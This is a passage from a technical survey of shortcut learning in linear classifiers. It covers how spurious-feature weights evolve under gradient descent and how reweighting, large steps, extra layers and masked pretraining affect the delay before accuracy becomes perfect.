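Weighting the groups does not help a linear model that can fit every training example, because gradient descent tends to the same max-margin classifier with or without the weights. In *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022) studied data with noise in every input and a spurious signal about as strong as the core one. They proved that if the majority outnumbers the minority by a large enough factor, the worst-group error stays above a fixed level as the number of inputs grows, even if the loss weights each group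 or adds a constant to its scores. Multiplying each group's margin by its own factor before computing the loss does change the classifier that gradient descent tends to. A smaller factor for the minority forces training to give its examples a larger margin, and the worst-group error then tends to zero as the number of inputs grows.

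## What remains of the spurious weight after accuracy is perfect

A model that memorises nothing can also keep a large spurious weight long after it has stopped making mistakes. The spurious weight becomes a negligible part of the score much later than accuracy becomes perfect, and on some datasets the weight never becomes negligible.

### An exact solution for four points

The four-point dataset separates these two times most clearly, because its accuracy is perfect from the start. Nagarajan and colleagues solved its training equations exactly for the exponential loss, under which an example with margin m pulls with strength e^(−m). Under gradient flow the two weights follow

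w_r′ = p e^(−(w_r + w_s)) + (1 − p) e^(−(w_r − w_s))

w_s′ = p e^(−(w_r + w_s)) − (1 − p) e^(−(w_r − w_s)).

Adding the two equations leaves only the majority margin, M = w_r + w_s, and subtracting them leaves only the minority margin, m = w_r − w_s:

M′ = 2p e^(−M) and m′ = 2(1 − p) e^(−m).

With both weights starting at zero, the solutions are

M = ln(1 + 2pt) and m = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

Both margins are positive at every t above zero. The robust weight is half their sum and the spurious weight is half their difference:

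w_s = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt)/(1 + 2(1 − p)t)].

This expression never decreases. The spurious weight climbs towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), half the log-odds, and stays there. Its share of the score fades only because the robust weight keeps growing, at the pace of ln t. For p = 0.9 the limit is 1.10:

| Time t | Majority margin | Minority margin | w_r | w_s | w_s / w_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 70% |
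| 10 | 2.94 | 1.10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 46% |
| 100 | 5.20 | 3.04 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 7.50 | 5.30 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 14.40 | 12.21 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 8% |

For large t, the solution also gives the time at which the spurious weight has fallen to a fraction s of the robust one:

t ≈ (p/(1 − p))^(1/(2s)) / (2√(p(1 − p))).

At p = 0.9, the ratio reaches 10% after about 98,000 units of time and 1% after about 10⁴⁸. The correlation affects these times far more than it affects the time to perfect accuracy. In Chiang's results the delay grew roughly in proportion to the log-odds, whereas this formula raises the odds to a power. Increasing p from 0.9 to 0.96 postpones the 10% mark from 98,000 units to about 20 million.

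The logistic loss leads to the same limit, because its pulls are almost equal to e^(−m) once the margins are large. At p = 0.9 and t = 1,000, the spurious weight is 1.11 instead of 1.10. When Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear model with this loss on 2,048 examples, the spurious weight's share appeared to level off, and it did so at a higher level when the correlation was stronger.

### A bound for other datasets

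Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the same slow fading occurs in all their "easy-to-learn" tasks, provided that the dataset meets one further condition. A task belongs to this class if:

- the robust features determine the label;
- their distribution is the same in training and in new data;
- the spurious feature is independent of them once the label is known;
- the spurious feature takes only two values in training, B and −B;
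- the robust and spurious features are separate inputs.

The further condition is that the robust features have the same distribution among the majority examples as among the minority examples. The max-margin classifier then ignores the spurious feature. For gradient flow on the exponential loss, starting from zero, the theorem bounds the ratio of the spurious feature's contribution to the robust features' contribution. Up to constant factors, and for large enough t, this ratio is

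at least ln[(c + p)/(c + √(p(1 − p)))] / (K ln(t + 1))

and at most ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln(t + 1).

Here K is the largest margin that the max-margin classifier gives to any training example when its smallest margin is 1, and c = 2(2K − 1)/B².

The upper bound holds because the spurious weight cannot pass its balance point and the robust contribution grows at least in proportion to ln t. The proof of the lower bound tracks how much spurious weight the model gains before the gradients become too small to add more. Both bounds are zero at p = ½. For the four points at p = 0.9, where K = 1 and c = 2, the numerator is 0.23 in the lower bound and 2.20 in the upper bound, compared with 1.10 in the exact solution. The bounds move further apart as the correlation strengthens, because only the upper bound grows without limit as p approaches 1.

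The theorem does not apply to Chiang's task, where the spurious feature can be wrong only on the mixed coordinates. The spurious feature is therefore not independent of the robust feature, and the majority and minority examples lie largely on different coordinates.

### Unequal group sizes and unequal difficulty

Nagarajan and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a linear model relies on a spurious feature it doesn't need. A statistical skew is a difference in the number of majority and minority examples. It makes the spurious weight grow early in training, and later gradients are too weak to outweigh that growth quickly. A geometric skew is a difference in the length of the weight vector needed to fit each group, and it changes the max-margin classifier itself. Reliance on the spurious feature therefore fades slowly if only a statistical skew causes it, but can be permanent if a geometric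 skew does.

To isolate the statistical skew, the team duplicated images. Copying an example changes the size of its group but adds no new input, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. They took 30,000 handwritten digits, split into classes 0–4 and 5–9, and made two versions of each. An added colour channel agreed with the label in one version and disagreed in the other. These 60,000 images were the control set, which had neither skew. They then repeated majority images until these outnumbered the minority ten to one, which gave 330,000 images.

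A fully connected network trained on the enlarged set was less robust to test-time changes in the added channel's brightness or its correlation with the label. So was a deeper image network on CIFAR-10, where the spurious feature was a coloured line. The enlarged sets contained no new images, so the extra reliance on the spurious feature must come from the group sizes. But the CIFAR-10 network trained on the control set was not fully robust either, and the team suspected further causes specific to neural networks.

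The argument for the geometric skew compares two ways of fitting the data. A model can use the robust features for every example, which requires a weight vector of some length L_all. It can also let the spurious feature handle the majority and use the robust features mainly for the minority, which requires a robust vector of length L_min plus some spurious weight. If L_min is much smaller than L_all, the second way gives the shorter vector overall. For a spurious feature of size 1, and leaving out some small terms, the max-margin classifier's spurious weight satisfies

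1 − 2√(L_min/L_all) ≤ w_s ≤ L_all/L_min − 1.

On the four points, a robust weight of 1 fits the minority and the whole dataset equally well, so the ratio is 1 and the upper bound forces the spurious weight to zero. By contrast, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images passed through a layer of random weights, the required length grew with the number of training examples, so it was shorter for a small minority than for the full dataset. Nagarajan and colleagues suspected that larger samples contain more hard examples, but did not settle on an explanation.

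### The permanent spurious weight in the one-hot task

Chiang's task has a strong geometric skew. The robust weights alone must have length √d to give every example a margin of 1, but a length of √(2νd) is enough for the minority examples, which lie entirely on the mixed coordinates. At ν = 0.04, the second length is 28% of the first.

The max-margin solution is the same shortest separating vector that gave the perceptron bound. For ν below ¼, its spurious weight is

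a = (1 − 4ν) · d/(d + 1),

in units of the smallest margin. Each matched weight is then 1 − a and each mixed weight is 1 + a. At d = 50 and ν = 0.04, the spurious weight is 0.82, the matched weights are 0.18 and the mixed weights are 1.82. The spurious feature supplies 82% of the margin on the matched coordinates. A little more spurious weight shortens 46 matched weights and lengthens only four mixed ones, so it pays until the matched weights are small.

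Holstege and colleagues describe this preference in general terms. If all inputs are rescaled to have the same variance and no correlations, the max-margin problem penalizes each squared weight in inverse proportion to the variance of the original direction, so weights on high-variance directions are penalized less. In the one-hot task, the spurious input has variance 1, while each robust coordinate has a variance of about 1/d.

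Under gradient descent, the infinite-time result for separable data implies that all three kinds of weight eventually grow in these proportions. A late-time approximation to the training equations gives a spurious weight of about 9.8 after a million units of time, compared with 3.39 when accuracy became perfect. The matched and mixed weights are then about 1.8 and 18.4. The spurious weight keeps growing forever here, in proportion to the other two, whereas on the four points it stops growing.

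Spreading the minority examples evenly over the coordinates removes the geometric skew. Every robust weight must then be at least 1 + |a|, so any nonzero spurious weight a makes the weight vector longer, and the max-margin solution has a = 0. At ν = 0.04, the spurious weight declines to 1.59 while the robust weights grow without limit. Accuracy is perfect after 32d units of time, but the spurious weight takes about 20 million × d units to fall to a tenth of the size of the robust weights.

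In Chiang's recorded weight curves, the spurious weights stayed above the average robust weight after accuracy became perfect, which fits this calculation. At d = 50 and ν = 0.04, the spurious weight is 2.7 times the average robust weight in the limit. If the minority examples were evenly spread, the spurious weight could not stay above the average, because perfect accuracy would require every robust weight to exceed it. Chiang's curves end too early to test whether the spurious weight keeps its share permanently.

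### Why Adam may end up elsewhere

The limit of 0.82 holds for plain gradient descent, but Chiang used Adam. When every step uses the full dataset, Adam first approaches the max-margin solution that measures the size of the weight vector by its largest absolute entry, and only much later the ordinary one, which uses Euclidean length. Fan and Szepesvári traced this switch to ε, a small constant, typically 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero in Adam's steps. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the steps become proportional to them, as in plain gradient descent.

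In the one-hot task, the first of these solutions has no spurious weight. Each mixed weight must be at least 1 + |a|, so the largest entry is as small as possible only when a = 0. Full-batch Adam should therefore first reduce the spurious feature's share towards zero and much later restore it. Fan and Szepesvári proved that, for step sizes that shrink as t^(−k) with k between ⅓ and 1, the time needed to get within a fixed distance of the ordinary margin grows as a power of 1/ε.

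These results do not carry over directly to small random batches. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) trained Adam on ten random points in 50 dimensions. It converged to the largest-entry solution when each step used the full dataset, but to a direction closer to the ordinary solution when each step used one example. They also proved that the limit of one-example Adam depends on the dataset. Their proofs assume that no input has a zero entry, but one-hot inputs are almost all zeros. The final share of the spurious weight under Chiang's training procedure is therefore unknown.

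### When the correlation reverses

The remaining spurious weight causes errors only if new data contain inputs on which it outweighs the robust weights. The four-point model has no such inputs, since all four possible inputs occur in training. Its accuracy therefore stays perfect if the correlation drops from 0.9 to 0.1. Late in training, however, this drop raises the model's average exponential loss by a factor of about 4.6, because most examples now have the smaller margin.

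In the one-hot task, reversing the correlation can pair matched coordinates with the wrong spurious value, which never happens in training. The margin on these inputs is the matched weight minus the spurious weight. At d = 50 and ν = 0.04, this margin is about −3.0 when accuracy becomes perfect, and it is still −0.65 at the max-margin solution. If the spurious feature were wrong on every example, a model with perfect accuracy on the training distribution would get only the four mixed coordinates right and reach 8% accuracy.

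Longer training with gradient descent cannot fix this when the correlation is strong. For large d, the limiting margin on these inputs is 1 − 2(1 − 4ν) = 8ν − 1, which is negative when the flip rate ν is below ⅛. At higher flip rates, the limiting model classifies them correctly, but a model stopped as soon as accuracy is perfect may not. For example, at ν = 0.25 and large d, the spurious weight is 0.96 when accuracy first becomes perfect, and the matched weights are still below 0.7.

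Nagarajan and colleagues measured such a failure on a health dataset, with a linear classifier that predicted whether a person's obesity level was low or high. In the original data, public transport use was almost unrelated to the label. The max-margin classifier gave this feature 0.8% of the weight vector's length and classified the whole test set correctly. They then selected a training set in which the feature agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for ten. The feature's share of the length rose to 12%. Accuracy was 99.5% on test cases where the feature agreed with the label and 57.2% where it disagreed.

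Noise inputs and a fixed training set can make the failure permanent, even on data built from the four points. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the spurious feature ten times as large as the robust one and added 298 noise inputs. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. The spurious feature matched the label in 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. After 50,000 passes through the training data, training accuracy was 100% and training loss was around 10⁻⁹, but test accuracy was below 40%.

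The model had fewer weights than training examples, so it could not have fitted arbitrary labels, but it only had to memorise the minority, about a tenth of the data. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the robust feature when the minority is small enough, there are enough noise inputs and the shortcut is large enough. Training approaches this classifier, so more steps would not remove the low test accuracy.

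### Linear regression

Regression with squared loss can discard a spurious feature completely, because the loss has a definite minimum. In Chiang's task, squared loss is zero only if every margin is exactly 1. A mixed coordinate must then give the same score with either spurious value, so the spurious weight must be zero. The time to reach perfect accuracy and the time for the spurious weight to become negligible are also much closer together. With evenly spread minority examples at ν = 0.04, accuracy is perfect after 4.2d units of time, and the spurious weight falls to 1% of the robust weights after about 30d.

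*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* gives a corresponding result for many core and spurious inputs that follow a joint normal distribution. The label is a linear function of the core inputs plus random noise. The paper measures reliance on the spurious inputs by replacing an example's core inputs with unrelated ones and calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original label. With more examples than inputs and no penalty on the weights, this covariance is zero on average over the label noise, because the least-squares solution equals the true weights plus an error from that noise that averages to zero.

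Adding a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the squared length of the weight vector, changes this result. The model can then lower its penalised loss by spreading weight over correlated inputs, much as the max-margin classifier does. Reliance on the spurious inputs rises from zero as the penalty increases, then falls again when the penalty is strong enough to suppress the whole output. The paper proves that, with enough data and uncorrelated core inputs of equal variance, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in the range where reliance is still rising. Tuning the penalty on data with the same correlation as the training set therefore favours a model that uses the spurious inputs.

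Some reliance can remain even without an explicit penalty. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* also studies a model that passes its inputs through a fixed random nonlinear layer and fits a linear regression to the layer's outputs. When these outputs far outnumber the training examples, the model makes nearly the same predictions as an ordinary linear regression with a positive ridge penalty. This built-in penalty depends on how nonlinear the layer is. In simulations with 2,000 examples, it was about 0.05 for the tanh function, which left a clear spurious correlation, and about 0.005 for a nearly linear function, which left almost none.

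## What shortens the delay

The model reaches perfect accuracy when the mixed weights overtake the spurious weight. This happens sooner if the spurious weight stays lower or the mixed weights grow in fewer steps. Reweighting the minority examples, taking larger steps, adding linear layers and pretraining can all shorten the delay, with different drawbacks. None guarantees that the finished model relies less on the spurious feature.

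### Weighting the minority examples more heavily

The spurious weight rises to the log-odds of the spurious feature because majority examples outnumber minority examples. Reweighting corrects this imbalance by multiplying the loss of each minority example by (1 − ν)/ν, which is 24 at ν = 0.04. Each group then has half of the total example weight, so the log-odds is zero.

In Chiang's experiment, single-layer models trained 12 to 19 times as fast in the control (ν = 0.50) as at ν = 0.04, which gives an idea of the possible gain. But every coordinate in the control is mixed, whereas a reweighted dataset with d = 50 and ν = 0.04 still has 46 matched coordinates.

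In the training equations for such a dataset, the two groups' contributions to the gradient of the spurious weight a cancel when all weights are zero, while each mixed weight bₓ starts to grow. The minority margin, bₓ − a, is therefore positive from the start. It can't fall back to zero, because the minority would then have a larger effect on a than the majority, as in the scaled four-point dataset. Under gradient flow from zero, the plateau disappears.

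The spurious weight still grows, because the spurious feature is still perfectly reliable on the matched coordinates. The mixed weights bₓ initially grow 12.5 times as fast as the matched weights bₘ, so the model soon fits the minority better than the majority, and the minority then has less effect on the spurious weight. The spurious weight rises until the two groups' margins are about equal, at a ≈ (bₓ − bₘ)/2. This is larger than the matched weights, so the model would misclassify matched coordinates if the correlation reversed. Longer training doesn't fix this, because reweighting the examples doesn't change the max-margin classifier. Reweighting makes the spurious feature uninformative everywhere, and so keeps its weight at zero, only if the minority examples are spread evenly over the coordinates.

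Multiplying the minority's loss by 5 instead of 24 still removes most of the delay. It lowers the balance point of the spurious weight from ln 24 (3.18), its value without reweighting, to ln 4.8 (1.57), and makes the mixed weights climb almost four times as fast at the start of the plateau. For large d, the time to perfect accuracy falls from about 9.3d to about 1.4d, with the average weight per example held at 1. With Adam, the lower balance point would still help, but much of the gain in speed would disappear because Adam rescales the gradients.

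The main drawback is that someone has to know which examples belong to the minority. In this task, a short first run could identify them, because after one full gradient step from zero the model misclassifies only the minority examples. A second run could then give those examples extra weight. With real data, the first run would also pick out mislabelled and unusually hard examples, and the second would give them extra weight too.

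Reweighting also makes random batches noisier. If a batch holds 32 examples and ν is 0.04, about 27% of batches contain no minority example and push the spurious weight up. The others push it down hard, because each minority example in them counts 24 times. Discarding majority examples until the groups are equal avoids weighting examples so heavily, but it would leave only about 80 of 1,000 examples, which is too few to cover 500 coordinates.

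### Very large steps and the perceptron

In classical theory, the step size is small enough for the loss to fall at every step. Much larger steps also work on separable data, and Tyurin explains why. After a huge first step, nearly all margins are also huge, whether positive or negative, so correctly classified examples have a pull of almost 0 and misclassified ones a pull of almost 1. The weights divided by the step size therefore follow the batch perceptron, which adds up the corrections for all misclassified examples at each step.

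On the plateau, with small steps, the majority examples keep contributing a weak gradient that holds the spurious weight at the log-odds. With huge steps, they stop contributing as soon as the model classifies them correctly, so the minority examples can bring the spurious weight back down.

For d = 50 and ν = 0.04, the first step sets the spurious weight to 0.46 and every robust weight to 0.01, in units of the step size. The model then misclassifies only the minority. Each later step lowers the spurious weight by 0.04 and raises the mixed weights by 0.01, so the initial gap of 0.45 between them shrinks by 0.05 per step. The model reaches perfect accuracy after 11 steps, compared with about 450 at a step size of 1.

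At d = 500 the run is less smooth. On the thirteenth step, the spurious weight overshoots to −0.02 and the model misclassifies the entire majority, so accuracy drops from 96% to 4%. The next step raises the spurious weight to 0.94, and it then falls again, this time to 0.02. That is below the mixed weights of 0.037, and accuracy is perfect after 37 steps instead of about 4,600.

The first descent takes roughly 1/(2ν) steps, so a rare minority still slows training. For instance, Tyurin's worst case for the batch perceptron has one example of the first class, with features (0.5, −1), and n − 1 examples of the second class, all with features (−0.5, −1). Multiplied by their labels, these become (0.5, −1) and (0.5, 1). This is the scaled four-point dataset with γ = 1/2 and a single minority example, although Tyurin does not describe it in terms of spurious features. The first step follows the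 n − 1 examples. Updates from the remaining example, each weighted by 1/n, then take about 0.3n steps to undo it.

*Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) also makes the single example smaller. That example has the features (γ, −γ) and the others have (γ, √(1 − γ²)), where γ is now the margin. On this dataset, gradient descent with a large constant step misclassifies at least one example for at least n/(16γ) steps. In both constructions, a shortcut works for every example except one.

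### Steps that adapt to the loss

The descent is slow because the batch perceptron divides the sum of its corrections by the size of the whole dataset, so a few misclassified examples produce a small step. Tyurin proposed dividing by the examples' total pull instead, which in the limit of large steps means dividing by the number of misclassified examples. On the worst-case dataset, plain gradient descent with a step size of 100 needed 308 steps and the normalised version needed two. On a deliberately imbalanced set of clothing images, normalising reduced the number of steps from 538 to 311. On the ordinary version of the same images, the normalised version was slightly slower, taking 3,160 steps at best compared with 2,778.

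Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, studied a related rule that sets the step to roughly η divided by the current loss. As the loss shrinks, so does its curvature, and the growing step compensates. They proved that, for inputs of length at most 1, the average of all weight vectors so far has a loss of at most e^(−γ²η/4) after 1/γ² steps. Because η can be arbitrarily large, this loss can be low enough to guarantee perfect accuracy on any finite separable dataset. A perceptron that corrects one example at a time also makes at most 1/γ² corrections.

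Zhang and colleagues also proved that no method that builds its weights from gradients over the full dataset can always do better. For any such method, there is a dataset on which it needs at least 1/(30γ²) or ln n/(8 ln 2) steps, whichever is smaller.

The next table applies these results to the one-hot task at ν = 0.04, with the spurious feature as a single input of ±1. The first three rows give calculated step counts for full-batch training from zero, and the last row gives the guarantee.

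| Method | d = 50 | d = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Step size 1 | about 450 | about 4,600 |
| Very large constant steps | 11 | 37 |
| Very large steps, normalised | 8 | 75 |
| Guarantee for adaptive steps, 1/γ² | 31 | 296 |

Normalising lowers the count slightly at d = 50 but doubles it at d = 500. When every misclassified group receives the full correction, the spurious weight jumps back and forth between 0.92 and −0.08, and the model converges only after the robust weights outgrow one of these values. Smaller corrections would let the spurious weight take values in between.

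For very large constant step sizes, Tyurin's general guarantee is n/γ² steps. At d = 50, the smallest dataset with the right proportions has 100 examples, so the guarantee is about 3,100 steps, while gradient descent actually takes 11. Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*, extended this kind of guarantee to any number of classes. They proved that once the step size passes a threshold set by the dataset, gradient descent classifies every example correctly within about 4n/γ² steps.

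### What large steps cost

With large steps, the loss stops being a useful measure of progress. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) shows that the loss first oscillates and then falls steadily, to about 1/(ηt) after t further steps with step size η. If η is proportional to the total number of steps T, the final loss is of order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors. The paper also gives a two-example dataset on which the loss stays at least of order 1/t for any constant step size that never lets it rise, so the faster rate there requires the loss to rise at some point.

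This faster rate concerns the loss. It helps accuracy less than it might seem because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it applies only once the loss is below about 1/n, when the model already classifies all or nearly all examples correctly. The large savings in the one-hot task come from the task's structure and don't follow from the theorem.

Several later papers study how long the oscillation can last. Wu and colleagues proved an upper limit proportional to the step size η. For data with two features, Crawshaw and Liu proved one that doesn't depend on the step size, and they conjectured that the same holds with more features. *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (Wen, Wen and Teng, 2026) disproved the conjecture by showing that with at least three examples and three features, the worst-case duration grows as a power of ln η. *Improved Convergence of Large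 Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) also proved an upper limit that is a power of ln η.

These results are compatible with the fixed limit of Musat and Boumal, because Musat and Boumal's dataset stays the same as the step size grows, while the worst-case dataset of Wen and colleagues can change with it. In a simulation by Wen and colleagues, the loss kept oscillating after the model had classified every example correctly, so waiting for a smooth loss curve may mean training for longer than perfect accuracy requires.

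Large steps also speed up training when the loss includes a penalty on the squared length of the weights. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) shows that they reduce the number of steps needed from about κ to about √κ, where κ is the condition number, which measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions.

In the one-hot task, a model trained with large steps relies on the shortcut about as much as one trained with small steps. When accuracy becomes perfect, the spurious weight supplies more than 85% of the margin on the matched coordinates with large steps, at both d = 50 and d = 500, and about 90% with small steps.

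None of these theorems covers Adam, and Chiang reports only one learning rate, so the experiment can't show how much a higher one would have helped.

### Extra linear layers

Chiang also trained two- and three-layer linear networks with hidden sizes of 10 and 32. These networks can represent no more than a single layer can, but they reached perfect accuracy much sooner. The table gives average step counts for the strongest correlation and for the control, including runs with the pretraining described below.

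| d | ν | 1 layer | 2 layers | 2 layers, pretrained | 3 layers | 3 layers, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 | 3,680 | 691 | 614 | 302 | 249 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 306 | 141 | 118 | 106 | 89 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 5,466 | 945 | 689 | 431 | 275 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 330 | 156 | 133 | 128 | 112 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 11,127 | 1,953 | 857 | 792 | 431 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 576 | 392 | 407 | 367 | 386 |

At d = 50 and ν = 0.04, a second layer makes training 5.3 times as fast and a third layer 12 times as fast. The control speeds up only by factors of 2.2 and 2.9, so the extra layers mostly shorten the delay that the shortcut causes. With the control's time subtracted, this delay stays roughly proportional to the log-odds at d = 50. With two layers it is 173, 177 and 192 steps per unit of log-odds at ν = 0.04, 0.10 and 0.25, and with three layers it is 62, 62 and 66. At d = 500 the delay grows faster than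 the log-odds.

*On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (Arora, Cohen and Hazan, 2018) analyzes how multiplying weight matrices changes gradient descent. Each layer's gradient scales with the other layers' weights, so the combined weights change faster as they grow.

For a network with N layers and one output, their rule takes a compact form. Let g be the step that a single-layer model would take, |w| the length of the combined weight vector, and g_w the part of g that points along w. The combined weights then change at the rate

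|w|^(2 − 2/N) · (g + (N − 1)g_w).

With N = 1, this is ordinary gradient descent. The rule assumes small steps and layers that start close to zero, or at least in balance with each other.

The factor in front multiplies the speed of every weight equally, so on its own it would take the model through the same sequence of weights in less time. In the single-layer solution for d = 50 and ν = 0.04, the length |w| is about 2 after 10 units of time and about 8 when accuracy becomes perfect. Dividing each interval between those two times by the factor reduces the total from 437 units to about 90 with two layers and about 55 with three. Chiang measured reductions of roughly this size, though the calculation leaves out the slow start from small weights and the term in g_w.

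The term in g_w changes the path as well as the speed, because it pushes the weights further in directions they have already moved. Early on the plateau, that direction is almost entirely the spurious one. After 10 units, the spurious weight is 1.93 and the whole vector has a length of 1.97, so the extra push at first mostly increases the spurious weight. Converging in fewer steps therefore doesn't show that a model relies less on the shortcut. In Chiang's two-layer networks, the spurious weight ended up above the average robust weight.

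Adding layers does not always speed up training. Arora and colleagues studied regression with a loss equal to the p-th power of the error and found a speedup only for p greater than 2. Earlier work had concluded that extra layers modestly slow training with squared loss.

Chiang used Adam, however, so the savings could have a more ordinary cause. Adam moves each weight by up to about 0.001 per step, and the score sums over all paths from the inputs to the output. Each input has 10 paths in a two-layer network with 10 hidden units, and 320 in a three-layer network with 10 and 32 hidden units. If all weights started near zero and moved at the maximum rate in helpful directions, the combined weight after t steps would be t/1000 with one layer, 10 · (t/1000)² with two and 320 · (t/1000)³ with three. It would reach 3.2, about the log-odds at ν = 0.04, after 3,200, 566 and 215 steps, respectively.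 Chiang's averages at d = 50 are 3,680, 691 and 302 steps.

This estimate ignores the starting weights and random batches, so the close match is partly luck. But the estimate suggests that the deeper networks were simply training at a higher effective learning rate. Width has a large effect in this estimate but none in the analysis by Arora and colleagues, where only depth matters. Varying the hidden sizes would show which account is right, and so would single-layer runs with a larger learning rate.

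### Learning to predict the spurious feature first

In the pretrained runs, Chiang first trained the network's bottom layer to predict the spurious feature from the robust one. The input had zeros in place of the spurious feature, like a hidden word in masked language modelling. Chiang then trained the network on the labels as usual, with the spurious feature visible.

A perfect prediction, which Chiang calls Π, is the probability of each value of the spurious feature given the robust feature. It is certain and points to the correct label on a matched coordinate, but it is 50:50 on a mixed coordinate.

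Chiang's first theorem is that Π carries at least as much information about the label as the spurious feature does. Once Π is known, the spurious feature adds no information about the robust feature, and therefore none about the label, which the robust feature determines. In the one-hot task with ν = 0.04 and equally common labels, the spurious feature carries 0.76 bits of information about the label and Π carries 0.92, out of a possible 1. Π carries more because it is 50:50 exactly where the spurious feature is unreliable, and the spurious feature alone doesn't show where that is.

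The second theorem shows that learning from Π need not require more data. Chiang constructs a classifier by counting how often each label occurs with each value of the spurious feature, using the predicted probabilities as fractional counts. With n examples, the classifier's expected distance from its limit shrinks like 1/n, the same rate as for a classifier that uses the spurious feature directly. In the limit, Chiang's classifier has no higher loss than the direct one and is linear in Π.

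Neither theorem explains the shorter delay on its own. Both assume a perfect Π. The second theorem counts examples rather than training steps, and it shows that a suitable learning method exists without showing that gradient descent behaves like it. Chiang notes two further gaps. First, the model learns to predict every word in a real sentence, and the prediction for another word could be more informative while itself depending on the spurious word. Second, in practice, people train the whole pretrained network further instead of feeding the predicted probabilities to a classifier.

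Π also can't end the plateau by itself. It carries no information about the label on the mixed coordinates, so a classifier based on Π alone has accuracy 1 − ν, the same as the spurious feature. The model must still learn the mixed weights one by one. But Π can fit the matched coordinates in place of the spurious feature, which weakens the push for the spurious weight to grow.

A small extension of the training equations shows how much this could save. Add an input that equals the predicted spurious value, ±1, on matched coordinates and 0 on mixed ones, and let c be its weight. With the small matched weights left out, the equations are

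c′ = (1 − 2ν)σ(−(c + a))

a′ = c′ − ν[σ(a − bₓ) − σ(−(bₓ + a))].

The two weights start at the same speed because both fit the matched coordinates equally well, but the minority examples push down only the spurious weight a. As c grows, the matched examples push a up less, and the minority's downward push becomes stronger than theirs. At ν = 0.04 and d = 50, the spurious weight peaks at about 1.5 instead of settling near 3.2, and then declines. The mixed weights overtake it after about 120 units of time, when both are close to 1.0, compared with 447 units without the extra input. At d = 500, the time falls from about 4,600 units to about 320. The reduction is larger because the spurious weight has longer to decline while the mixed weights climb.

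Chiang's results follow the same pattern. For two-layer networks at ν = 0.04, pretraining cut the number of steps by 11% at d = 50, 27% at d = 100 and 56% at d = 500 (from 1,953 to 857). In the recorded weight curves, the spurious weights of the pretrained networks stopped growing after a few steps. In the control, Π is 50:50 on every coordinate, so it should be useless. Pretraining with it made no clear difference at d = 500, though the average step counts at d = 50 and d = 100 were 12% to 16% lower.

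Pretraining also made the outcome less predictable. At d = 500 and ν = 0.04, the standard deviation rose from 113 steps to 443, about half the new mean.

Pretraining enlarges the weights on the robust feature, which could give it an unfair advantage over the spurious feature. To offset this, Chiang set two rows of the first layer by hand so that the spurious feature entered the network at the same scale as the prediction, but the networks without pretraining did not get the same adjustment. Larger first-layer weights can speed up a two-layer network whatever they encode, so part of the gain from pretraining could come from scale alone. Testing a network with first-layer weights of the same size but no useful predictions would separate the effect of scale from the effect of the predictions.

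The step counts also exclude pretraining, and Chiang does not report how many steps it took. The results therefore show a shorter delay on the labelled task, but not that total training is shorter. Pretraining needs no labels, though, so it can be worthwhile when labelled data are scarce or when one pretrained network is used for several tasks.

### Masking tests on text

To test the idea on language, Chiang pretrained BERT, a standard language model, under different masking rules and then trained it on two tasks with known spurious words. If pretraining helps because the model learns to predict the spurious words, it should help less when those words are never masked. As a control, another version left the same number of randomly chosen words unmasked.

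The first task was to find the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. A model can memorise the names in its training data instead of using the context, so the names count as the spurious feature. Chiang tested the models on the original articles and on copies with unfamiliar names. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of names found with the share of answers that are right.

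The second task was to detect hateful tweets. Chiang selected hateful training examples that all mentioned an identity group, because a model trained on the full data had shown little bias. Chiang measured the share of harmless tweets mentioning an identity group that the model flagged as hateful.

| Pretraining | F1, original names | F1, unfamiliar names | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
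| None | 61.5 | 38.7 | 46.3% |
| Ordinary masking | 74.2 | 56.5 | 25.1% |
| Random words left unmasked | 72.7 | 56.5 | 25.7% |
| Spurious words left unmasked | 72.9 | 53.2 | 32.5% |

Leaving the spurious words unmasked lowered performance on unfamiliar names by 3.3 points and raised the share of wrongly flagged tweets by 6.8 points. Performance on the original names hardly changed, so the difference isn't due to a generally weaker model. Both gaps are several times the standard deviation across the five runs per setting.

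Most of the benefit of pretraining remained, however. On unfamiliar names, a model that had never practised predicting the spurious words still gained 14.5 of the 17.8 points that separate random unmasking from no pretraining. On the tweets, it achieved about two thirds of the reduction in false alarms. Predicting the spurious feature accounts for roughly a fifth of the gain in the first task and a third in the second. These tests measured errors after training had finished, so they support Chiang's claim about reliance on spurious words but do not show how long a plateau lasts.

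## Whether nonlinear networks show the same delay

In the linear tasks, the robust feature is already among the inputs, and the model only has to give it enough weight. A nonlinear network may first have to learn to compute that feature from inputs that individually carry no information about the label. A spurious feature can then slow both steps, and the delay is not guaranteed to end.

### A shortcut beside an XOR feature

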